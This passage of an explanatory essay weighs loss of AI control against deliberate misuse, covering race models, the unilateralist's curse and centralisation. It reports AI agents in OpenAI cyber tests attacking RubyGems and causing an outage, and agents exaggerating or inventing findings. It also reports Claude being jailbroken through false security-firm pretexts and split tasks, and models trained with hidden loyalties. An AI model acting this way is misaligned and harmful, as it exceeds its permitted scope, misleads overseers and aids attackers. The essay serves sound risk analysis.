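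Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) fits the earlier period better. Vaughan studied why NASA launched Challenger in 1986 even though engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. She found that each time, they had analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and approved the next flight. Every flight that came back safely made the damage seem more normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and it is disturbing because the people involved were mostly following the rules.

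Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Its report describes cheating by models as a common problem, and the company had patched the vast majority of the cheats it had seen. The test also asked agents to hack things, so an alert about hacking probably looked less alarming than it would have elsewhere in the company. This is partly a guess, because OpenAI has not published its staff's reasons for letting the run continue. The process also took about two months, whereas at NASA it took years.

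Vaughan's second idea, structural secrecy, has firmer support. Large organisations divide work among departments, so each department sees only part of the evidence, even when nobody hides anything. At OpenAI, one team saw the messages in May, responders saw them in June, and different people dealt with the outage in July without understanding what the others had found.

Other researchers are more optimistic about dangerous technology. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts examined why American aircraft carriers had so few accidents despite being crowded and dangerous. One reason was that even the most junior person on deck could halt flight operations without asking a superior. The staff on call at OpenAI on 27 June were well placed to call a similar halt, but they advised against it. The company says it is now developing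 tools that let responders halt tests quickly. How much these tools help will depend on whether staff expect approval or trouble if they stop a costly run over a false alarm.

Navies had decades to learn this, and their aircraft did not become much more capable every few months. AI developers have less time, and the system they studied last year may not behave like the one they are testing now. This is one reason for the calls to slow down.

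### Resignations and dismissals

Warnings also depend on staff who are willing to give them. In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and passed its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Spreading safety work across a company can bring it closer to the people who build the systems, but it can also make structural secrecy worse if nobody has the job of putting the evidence together.

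In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) recounts his warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but he considered current models low-risk.

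David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company by early October and called its culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI says the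 dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

The public evidence does not show which side is right. A company that invites outsiders in has to protect some information, and the researchers may have broken a reasonable rule. But METR's summer investigation relied on OpenAI staff to answer questions and find data, and the next one will too. The three researchers said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, the next team that notices something strange in a training run may be slower to tell its own leaders and outside inspectors.

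## Do fewer developers make loss of control less likely?

OpenAI has not explained why it resumed its cyber tests so soon after its agents caused an outage in July 2026, but a company with several close rivals has an obvious reason to hurry. With fewer frontier developers, each would have less reason to hurry, and there would be fewer systems that could go wrong. Both changes would make loss of control somewhat less likely, but neither would help a developer that takes every precaution and still does not know how to control its system.

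### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out the effect of competition in *Racing to the Precipice*, a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. The race works like this:

1. Each of n teams has some ability to build AI, which is a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
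3. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's system is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. A small μ means the teams differ little in ability, so cutting corners is a good way to win. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

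In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's ability, including its own. Suppose they have all chosen the same s, and one considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s·e to the team, since either system would work with probability s and the team loses e if the rival's does. The cost is that the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its system is now less safe by ε. The gain and the cost balance when

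s·e/μ = 1/n

Since s cannot exceed 1, the equilibrium is

s = min(1, μ/(n·e))

Safety falls as the number of teams rises because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while cutting corners on safety still helps it overtake the others just as much.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, which makes a disaster 50% likely. Five teams each choose s = 0.2, which makes a disaster 80% likely. A lone team has no competitors, so it chooses s = 1 and there is no disaster.

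Reducing the number of teams is only one way to make the race safer. Safety depends on the number of teams (n) multiplied by their enmity (e), so when μ = 1, five teams with an enmity of 0.2 would be as careful as a lone team. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects, and steering research towards kinds of AI where recklessness brings little advantage, which would raise μ.

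The race is more dangerous when teams know their own ability. At μ = e = 1, the risk of disaster rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five, whether each team knows only its own ability or every team's. Extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own ability, because weak teams are the most tempted to take risks and the winner of a large field is seldom weak. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

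### Longer races

Real developers compete for years and can respond to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance. Both risk a disaster once the more advanced system gets ahead of what safety research can handle. In one equilibrium, equally advanced firms both pause when they are only slightly past that point, but race when they are well past it. Racing at full speed can also be an equilibrium, even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. Having only two developers therefore does not guarantee restraint, though restraint may be easier to achieve early.

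*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. This supports the older model's conclusion about the number of developers. But the paper also cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which secrecy is harmful, because hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace. The older model differs on secrecy because its race happens only once, so there is no pace to keep to. In a long race, each firm needs to see whether the other is holding back.

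The basic trade-off between speed and safety is real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors, and that much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. The values of μ and e for today's developers are much harder to establish, so the model can show which way the risk moves, but its percentages are not forecasts.

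### When nobody knows how to be safe

A lone team is perfectly safe in this race because the model lets any team achieve total safety by going slowly enough. The experiments on reward-seeking and hidden aims give reason to doubt that real developers can do this. Suppose instead that even the most careful team's system is safe with probability q at most, so that the chance of disaster is

1 − q·s

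The 2013 model does not include this ceiling. Adding it does not change how careful the teams are, because it reduces what teams gain by winning and what they lose by being careless in the same proportion. The table shows the results for μ = e = 1.

| Teams | Safety chosen (s) | Chance of disaster if total safety is possible (q = 1) | Chance of disaster if q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 30% |
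| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 80% | 86% |

Going from five teams to one is still a great improvement at q = 0.7. But the remaining team fails 30% of the time even though it means well and has no competitors, and further control over who builds AI would not lower that figure.

Having fewer teams also helps less when q is lower, which is when developers know less about how to control their systems. Going from five teams to one lowers the chance of disaster by 0.8q. At q = 0.7, that is a drop of 56 percentage points, but at q = 0.2 it is only 16 points, from 96% to 80%.

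A lone developer might use the lack of competition to raise q. Bostrom imagined a case in which part of the control mechanism could be added only after the rest of the system was finished, and adding it would take six months. In a close race, stopping for that long might let a less careful team take the lead, but a lone developer could take the time. It would still have to realise that the work was necessary, and the work would have to succeed.

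### More developers, more chances

In the race model, only one team wins, so there is only one chance of disaster. In reality, several companies run frontier systems at the same time, and any of them could lose control. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for an agent's repeated tasks, where n is the number of developers and p is each one's chance of causing a disaster. With p = 10%, the total risk is 10% for one developer and 41% for five. With p = 30%, the figure for the lone team above, it is 83% for five. The total risk rises with the number of developers even if competition doesn't make any of them more careless.

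This argument came up in the online discussion of Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an essay by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. A reader compared building an AI system to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some bad balls. More projects mean more draws, and the reader thought one bad draw would do more harm than a good one could prevent, because destroying is easier than defending.

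But each new system carries its own risk, and one developer can train many. A company that trained ten models, each with a 5% chance of disaster, would face a total risk of about 40%. Closing four companies out of five does little to reduce the risk if the fifth takes over their chips and trains five times as many systems. It helps only if the remaining company trains fewer systems than all five would have, or makes each one safer.

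The developers' failures are not independent either, as the mistakes involving their shared testing contractor showed. Bostrom warned that publishing code and algorithms could make different developers' systems more alike, and so more likely to share a flaw.

Suppose, at the extreme, that five developers use the same method, which either works for all of them or fails for all. With p = 10%, the chance of at least one failure is then 10% instead of 41%, but the chance that all five fail rises from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Shared methods are therefore especially dangerous if people rely on sound systems to restrain a faulty one. Closing some of the companies would also reduce the risk by less than the formula suggests if they share methods.

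One of the essay's co-authors replied to the reader that a single good project might save the rest by finding a reliable way to align AI, or by producing convincing evidence that the usual training methods are dangerous. The same arithmetic applies to discoveries. If each company has a 20% chance of finding a solution, the chance that at least one of five companies finds one is 67%. The reader doubted that a company would give such a valuable secret to its competitors. The co-author acknowledged that the balance could easily reverse once AI was able to design weapons that could end the world.

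More developers might raise the ceiling, q, while competition lowers s. Five teams that choose s = 0.2 cause a disaster 80% of the time even if they know exactly how to make AI safe, so a safety discovery would not help them much. But if the teams had little enmity toward each other, or if a regulator made them careful, they could make full use of it. So having several developers is a better idea when something other than their number keeps them from racing.

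### The unilateralist's curse

Several developers can be more dangerous than one, even if they are all altruists who don't care which of them comes first. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose any of several groups could take some step, such as releasing an AI system, and each will do so only if it believes this would do more good than harm. Their estimates contain honest errors, and only one group has to act for the step to be taken, so the most optimistic group effectively decides for everyone.

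The formula is the same as before, except that p is now the probability that a group mistakes a harmful step for a beneficial one. If the true value of the step is −1, and the groups' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. With four groups, the chance that at least one takes the step is about 50%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. The groups could share their evidence, although they might still disagree. Each could demand a wider margin of benefit before acting, because its own estimate may be the most optimistic. If the true values also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, each of four groups should act only if its estimate is above 1.

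The groups could also let a majority decide, or agree to obey one member. Even choosing that member arbitrarily, for example by height, would remove the bias, though it would not protect against that member's mistakes. Scientists have agreed to collective restraint before. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and they kept to this until the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

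The curse depends on how many groups can independently decide to go ahead. A government could reduce that number without closing any companies by requiring them all to get permission from the same body. But the curse also works in reverse. If every member of that body had a veto, the most pessimistic member could block a good project, so the body might refuse too much.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority, such as Harriet Tubman, have often done great good. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that general conformity might have made history worse. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) points out that institutions often catch one person's mistakes. For example, a researcher can reasonably put forward a promising drug that may have side effects, because later trials will test it. He thinks the curse matters most for rare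 disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where society lacks these protections. He thought future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would fit all three categories.

This limit on the argument seems right. A maverick's mistake is tolerable when others can correct it, but nobody can recall published model weights, and a bad enough loss of control could be permanent. The same reasoning does not justify silencing people who warn of danger. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, as a case where conformity might have been a mistake. An employee who warns the public about an AI system also acts unilaterally, but usually to stop something irreversible.

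### A single Western project

The most drastic way to have fewer developers is to merge the leading American companies, or to close all but one. Hadshar and Davidson call this centralising, meaning that only one project pre-trains the most advanced models. They expect it to reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much, since teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could also limit racing between separate companies. Competition also has some safety benefits, because rivals examine one another's systems and may publish safety research to look responsible.

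Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because the project's leaders might abuse their power. They are very unsure of this and present the essay as a rough research note. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many people do. A reader who thinks loss of control is much more likely might accept more concentration of power to prevent it, but only if they also believed that a single project would be safer.

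Having fewer developers might not make loss of control less likely, because a single project could easily become a secret one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, makes this argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He predicts that only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the most advanced AI was aligned, and that an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. The project would hesitate to consult outside experts, since any of them might leak its secrets. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that its makers believe is aligned.

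This is a prediction, but there are good reasons to take it seriously. Bostrom argued that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because it soon becomes obvious when a system cannot do its job. Outsiders are therefore particularly useful for judging safety. The incidents of 2026 support this, since outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems.

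Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he feared it would intensify the race. He changed his mind because he thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and foreign governments will learn of a secret project anyway. The wartime Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress, but the Soviet Union found out about it. His argument fits the numbers of the 2013 model fairly well. When teams go from knowing no one's ability to knowing everyone's, the risk rises from 50% to 67% for two teams, but only from 80% to 83% for five, because five teams are already very reckless without that knowledge.

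He would still keep the weights secret. He wants developers to publish their arguments for why a system is safe and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. A single project could in principle do the same, but it would have no competitors to point out when it stopped.

### A race between states

A national project can also start a new race. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce a powerful chain reaction, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told his colleagues because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

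*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an American project to build superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. The project's supporters assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival such as China would see the project as a threat to its survival, and could try to steal the results or attack the project before it finished. Good security makes theft harder, which leaves attack as the rival's main option. It also tends to concentrate the work in one place, where a single strike could do more damage.

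If AI could give one state a decisive advantage, loss of control would also be more likely. AI would probably have to improve extremely fast to give a state that advantage, because otherwise other states could keep up. Methods that controlled last month's system might then fail on this month's, and developers would have little time to find new ones. Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on the assumption of a decisive advantage, so it is much weaker against a project that expects AI to spread gradually through the economy.

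Hadshar and Davidson are less sure about the effect on China. Pooling American chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety work. But China might centralise too, the project might be slow and bureaucratic, and pausing a project meant to beat China would be politically difficult.

Fear of the rival could also persuade a government to take enormous risks. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. Rating the two outcomes as equally bad corresponds to an enmity of 1 in the race model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might accept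 a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

Katzke and Futerman think that informed states would usually prefer to hold back together. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 9.5, that threshold would rise to about 67%.

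*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also finds that self-interest could favour a moratorium. In its model, a country that races and wins has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If nobody causes a catastrophe, the winner's payoff is 1 and the loser's is 1 − W. Suppose two evenly matched countries are pausing, and either could be certain of winning by racing alone. Each would still do better to keep pausing if W were below 0.3. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, concludes that states that see the cost of coming second as infinite will rationally give up safety for speed. The papers disagree largely about how bad coming second would be, or at least how bad governments believe it would be.

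A joint international project, such as the one described in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), would remove competition from the rival state as well as from rival companies. An undetected flaw in the project's methods could still affect every system it built, and there would be no other frontier developer to try a different approach.

Hadshar and Davidson mention a compromise in which several projects continue, but each needs a central body's approval before it trains a much more capable system. This would limit the unilateralist's curse without leaving all the research to one team. But the body would have to judge whether each system was safe enough, and it could use only the tests that developers already find inadequate.

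## When is deliberate misuse the greater danger?

In the 2013 race model, a safe system is a success for the team that built it, whatever the team then does with it. But a system that follows its instructions perfectly can still cause a catastrophe if the person instructing it wants one.

Someone who deliberately misuses AI may be an outsider or an insider. Outsiders use a model that somebody else built, usually by paying for access or downloading its weights. Insiders own or run the most capable systems. They include a developer's executives, staff with special access, and officials of a government that can command the company. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly distinguish users from designers, and they count anyone who steals a model's weights as a designer, because a thief can retrain the model.

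In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, distinguishes misuse for destruction, which he expects mainly from individuals and small groups, from misuse for seizing power, which he expects from larger and more established actors. He worries substantially more about misuse for seizing power. Controlling a few frontier developers mostly helps with misuse for destruction.

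### What misuse depends on

Anyone who misuses AI needs a system that obeys them. Suppose a plan has 20 independent steps and nobody corrects the system's mistakes. If the system carries out each step as intended 90% of the time, the whole plan works about 12% of the time. At 99%, it works about 82% of the time. Better alignment may therefore, at some point, make misuse the greater danger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that partial alignment could leave us with both dangers, since a system might be obedient enough for one catastrophic attack and still be at risk of escaping control.

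Misuse by outsiders also depends on how many people can get hold of the capability. If N people have access, a share m of them would attempt a mass attack, and each attempt succeeds with probability a, the expected number of successful attacks is

N × m × a

Suppose 100 million people have access, one in ten million would attempt an attack, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success. Ten people then try, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. If only 100,000 people had access and the same share would attempt an attack, the chance would be about 0.05%. This difference in risk is the best argument for limiting a dangerous capability to a few people.

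Amodei argues that AI could also remove a natural protection, which is that people able to release a plague rarely want to kill at random. Today such a person is probably a highly trained biologist with a career to lose. A powerful model could give the same ability to people who have the motive but not the training. He takes seriously the objection that many of these people would lack the patience for a project lasting months, and he thinks an attack probably wouldn't come as soon as one became widely possible. But he thinks the risk is serious over several years and millions of users.

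The chance of success, a, depends on defence. Amodei is more worried about biology than hacking because a pathogen spreads by itself, while detection and vaccination require organising huge numbers of people quickly. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make custom DNA fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He sees at least some hope that defenders can keep up in computer security.

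Insiders benefit when powerful AI is scarce, because a group can seize power most easily with a capability that nobody else can match. Amodei thinks that countering AI-run weapons, hacking and propaganda would require comparably powerful AI. Exclusive access to AI therefore mostly increases the danger from insiders, while the spread of cheap AI mostly increases the danger from outsiders.

Insider misuse also resembles loss of control in how long the harm could last. A dictatorship with an obedient AI army might be as hard to reverse as a takeover by the AI itself. A biological attack could kill millions, but the survivors could still change their laws and defences. Loss of control remains the greater danger when systems are very capable but unreliable, because a would-be dictator could not depend on them.

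### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

AI already follows hackers' instructions well enough to be useful to them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

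The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to do 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, and the AI searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. In one sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes. People intervened mainly to approve important steps, such as moving from searching to attacking.

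Claude's training should have made it refuse. The operators got round this by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. They mostly used ordinary, freely available hacking tools.

The AI exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it was a modest one here because people could check the results before the next important step. The operation also depended on a service that Anthropic controlled, so the company could ban the accounts. It could not have done that to hackers running an open-weight model on their own computers.

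Less than a year later, this way of working was no longer limited to states. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, found similar methods among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Free software now reproduces much of the framework that the 2025 group built. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that technical skill no longer separates low-risk attackers from high-risk ones, and that how well they coordinate the AI's work matters more.

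One case suggests how defence could fall behind. A group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malicious software and, if so, rewrite it until it went undetected. Defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, because making new ones took time. In another case, criminals went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

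These are selected cases, and Anthropic says they are not typical of misuse. They also cannot show how many of the break-ins would have happened without AI. But apart from one case of distillation, they all involved models weaker than the company's strongest, Fable and Mythos.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The evidence is less alarming in biology, at least for the models of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use and that is not known to cause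 disease. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Forecast for all three core tasks | 27% | 12% |

The last row shows what a group of biologists and skilled forecasters had predicted. AI did not significantly increase completion of the core tasks, and it helped far less than the forecasters expected. But only nine people completed all three tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers estimated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

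After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The trial's results are compatible with a doubling but make a tripling look unlikely, though Anthropic may not have measured quite the same thing.

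Participants in the trial struggled even though they could use OpenAI's o3. One of the trial's researchers notes, in reflections published by METR (2026), that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But the models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, which a novice could not recognise as wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading instructions.

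The trial ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological answers, so those safeguards do not explain the weak result. The participants did not have to set up a laboratory or buy materials, as a real attacker would, and they did some of the steps separately and in simplified form. Most people still failed, even though these conditions made the work easier for both groups.

### What newer models may have changed

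The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and pointed to newer, specialised systems that make fewer mistakes in analysing DNA sequences and planning experiments. Mistakes of these kinds held participants back when they had to assemble DNA. If general models have improved in the same way, a repeat of the trial could have a different result, although better advice would not necessarily make anyone better at handling cells.

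Developers had already become less confident. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. According to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), Anthropic said in September 2026 that it still considers its 2025 models well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give that assurance for its current models.

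A trial of novices cannot settle that second concern, because people with laboratory experience can recognise a wrong answer, ask a better question and carry out the advice. Anthropic blocked one request for help with a grant application to study changes that might make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research could lead to better vaccines as well as a more dangerous virus, so the person asking may have meant no harm.

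AI also helped people more in computer-based studies than in the laboratory trial. Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices with and without AI on tasks done entirely at a computer (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). With AI, novices can outscore experts on tests of biological knowledge. The more laboratory work people can order from a company or leave to robots, the more these results will matter.

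In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would expect the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future version of the trial found that AI made laboratory success five times as likely. The forecast risk grows more slowly than laboratory success, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught. But these forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help in the trial, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

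### How a few insiders could seize power

Insiders have a different problem from terrorists, because seizing a country and governing it has always taken many people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could change this. Their argument has three parts:

1. AI could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can delay an illegal order, and employees can warn the press. AI systems that did their jobs might simply obey.
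2. AI systems could be loyal to one person. A head of state might openly demand this of military systems, or somebody inside a developer might secretly train it into a model that appears to serve everyone. If AI systems help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
3. A few people could have exclusive access to the best systems. If AI speeds up AI research, one company might pull far ahead, and its leaders could use capabilities in strategy, hacking or weapons design that nobody outside has.

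The third part is already true to a small extent, since developers use their models before they release them. There is some evidence that the second is possible too. Højmark and colleagues successfully trained versions of an open-weight model to please OpenAI's leadership, although only on short coding tasks. It would be much harder to create a loyalty that survives years of varied use and that no tester discovers.

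The first part is more speculative because it requires AI to do much physical and administrative work. But AI would not have to replace an entire army, since some coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the armed forces stayed out of the way. Amodei similarly argues that existing dictatorships need people to carry out their orders, and that those people sometimes refuse. He fears that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

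Would-be dictators also face the control problem. If their AI systems only appear loyal, a coup could give power to the systems, and the plotters would already have removed the soldiers and officials who might have resisted. This risk might deter cautious plotters, but many plotters in the past have been reckless.

### Who counts as an insider to worry about

Amodei ranks the actors he fears by severity, starting with the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward for the head of one. Companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but they control data centres and frontier models, and some have tens or hundreds of millions of daily users. He thinks a company could use its products to manipulate those users, and that ordinary corporate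 governance, which is designed to protect shareholders, is unlikely to be enough.

This admission carries some weight because it goes against his company's interests. His ranking is still open to question, since it puts his own industry last and supports the export controls on China that he has long wanted. A citizen of a country with no frontier developer might reasonably rank the American government or an American company higher.

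TVW quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". He worries more about control of information than about coups. CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026) describes his evidence to a UK parliamentary group, in which he predicted that AI assistants would come between people and most of what they read. People would then need many different assistants for the same reason that they need many different newspapers. He also opposed regulating research and development, because he expects such rules to protect the largest companies from competition. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him as saying that it is arrogant to think only a few are capable of controlling AI.

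LeCun's ranking depends partly on his belief that AI is still far from human or even animal intelligence, and that an AI takeover is therefore a remote prospect. Someone who expects much more capable systems soon could share his fear of monopoly and still rank loss of control higher. LeCun also criticizes AI agents for being unable to predict the consequences of their actions, which is another reason to worry about controlling them.

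Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reached a similar conclusion in an August 2026 essay. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he considers the biggest risk to be one government or entity having too much power over AI. Meta would benefit if governments adopted this view and regulated less, but that does not make the argument wrong. *All Watched Over* (2026) warns that power could become concentrated by default, in a few organisations or in AI itself, and rejects the idea that only governments and a few laboratories should have advanced AI.

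### Reducing one kind of misuse without increasing the other

Licences, chip controls and secret weights make it harder for outsiders to misuse the most capable AI. They also leave fewer people with access to it, and exclusive access is one of the conditions for a seizure of power. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin finds the same conflict in surveillance. Surveillance may be necessary to find terrorists who might use dangerous AI, but a government could keep it and use it against its critics. Martin rates a stable worldwide dictatorship as less plausible than a catastrophic war, though these ratings are only first impressions.

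Having fewer developers means fewer potential plotters. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of containing a group that tries to seize power. The chance of at least one attempt is then 2% with one developer and about 10% with five. But if rivals with comparable AI would defeat nine attempts out of ten, the risk of a successful seizure with five developers is about 1%. A lone developer is safer only if an attempt would fail more than half the time without rivals to resist it.

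One reply is that governments can place checks on insiders. Even if only a few organisations can build the best systems, more people can share in deciding what those systems do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest training models to refuse to help with a coup no matter who gives the order, having auditors check models for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest capabilities. Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to build private stocks of military hardware, and not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accounting for it. For the most powerful military systems, he would consider oversight by branches of government other than the executive.

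These checks could remove much of the conflict, because they restrict insiders without giving outsiders the weights. They work best if they are set up before anyone has a decisive advantage, since a group that already controls the strongest AI has less reason to accept inspectors. They also need an independent enforcer. A government can restrain a company, but the courts, the legislature or other countries would have to restrain a government that is itself the danger.

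An audit for hidden loyalties has the same weaknesses as a test for misalignment, and an insider who planted one would also know which tests to prepare the model for.

A model taught to refuse its own developer could also refuse a legitimate order by mistake, such as one to shut down other AI systems during an emergency, which would make control harder. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that developers could, in principle, align AI with everyone's interests instead. Until developers know how to do that, they have to choose how far a model should obey the people who run it, even though the obedience that helps keep the model under control can also help a plotter.

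## How do experts weigh misuse against loss of control?

Experts think misuse and loss of control each have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, but their estimates do not clearly show which is more dangerous. In the most detailed comparison, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks.

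### Three rounds of estimates

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their answers. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Participants needed at least two years of relevant experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Many worked at universities, and only nine worked at frontier AI companies.

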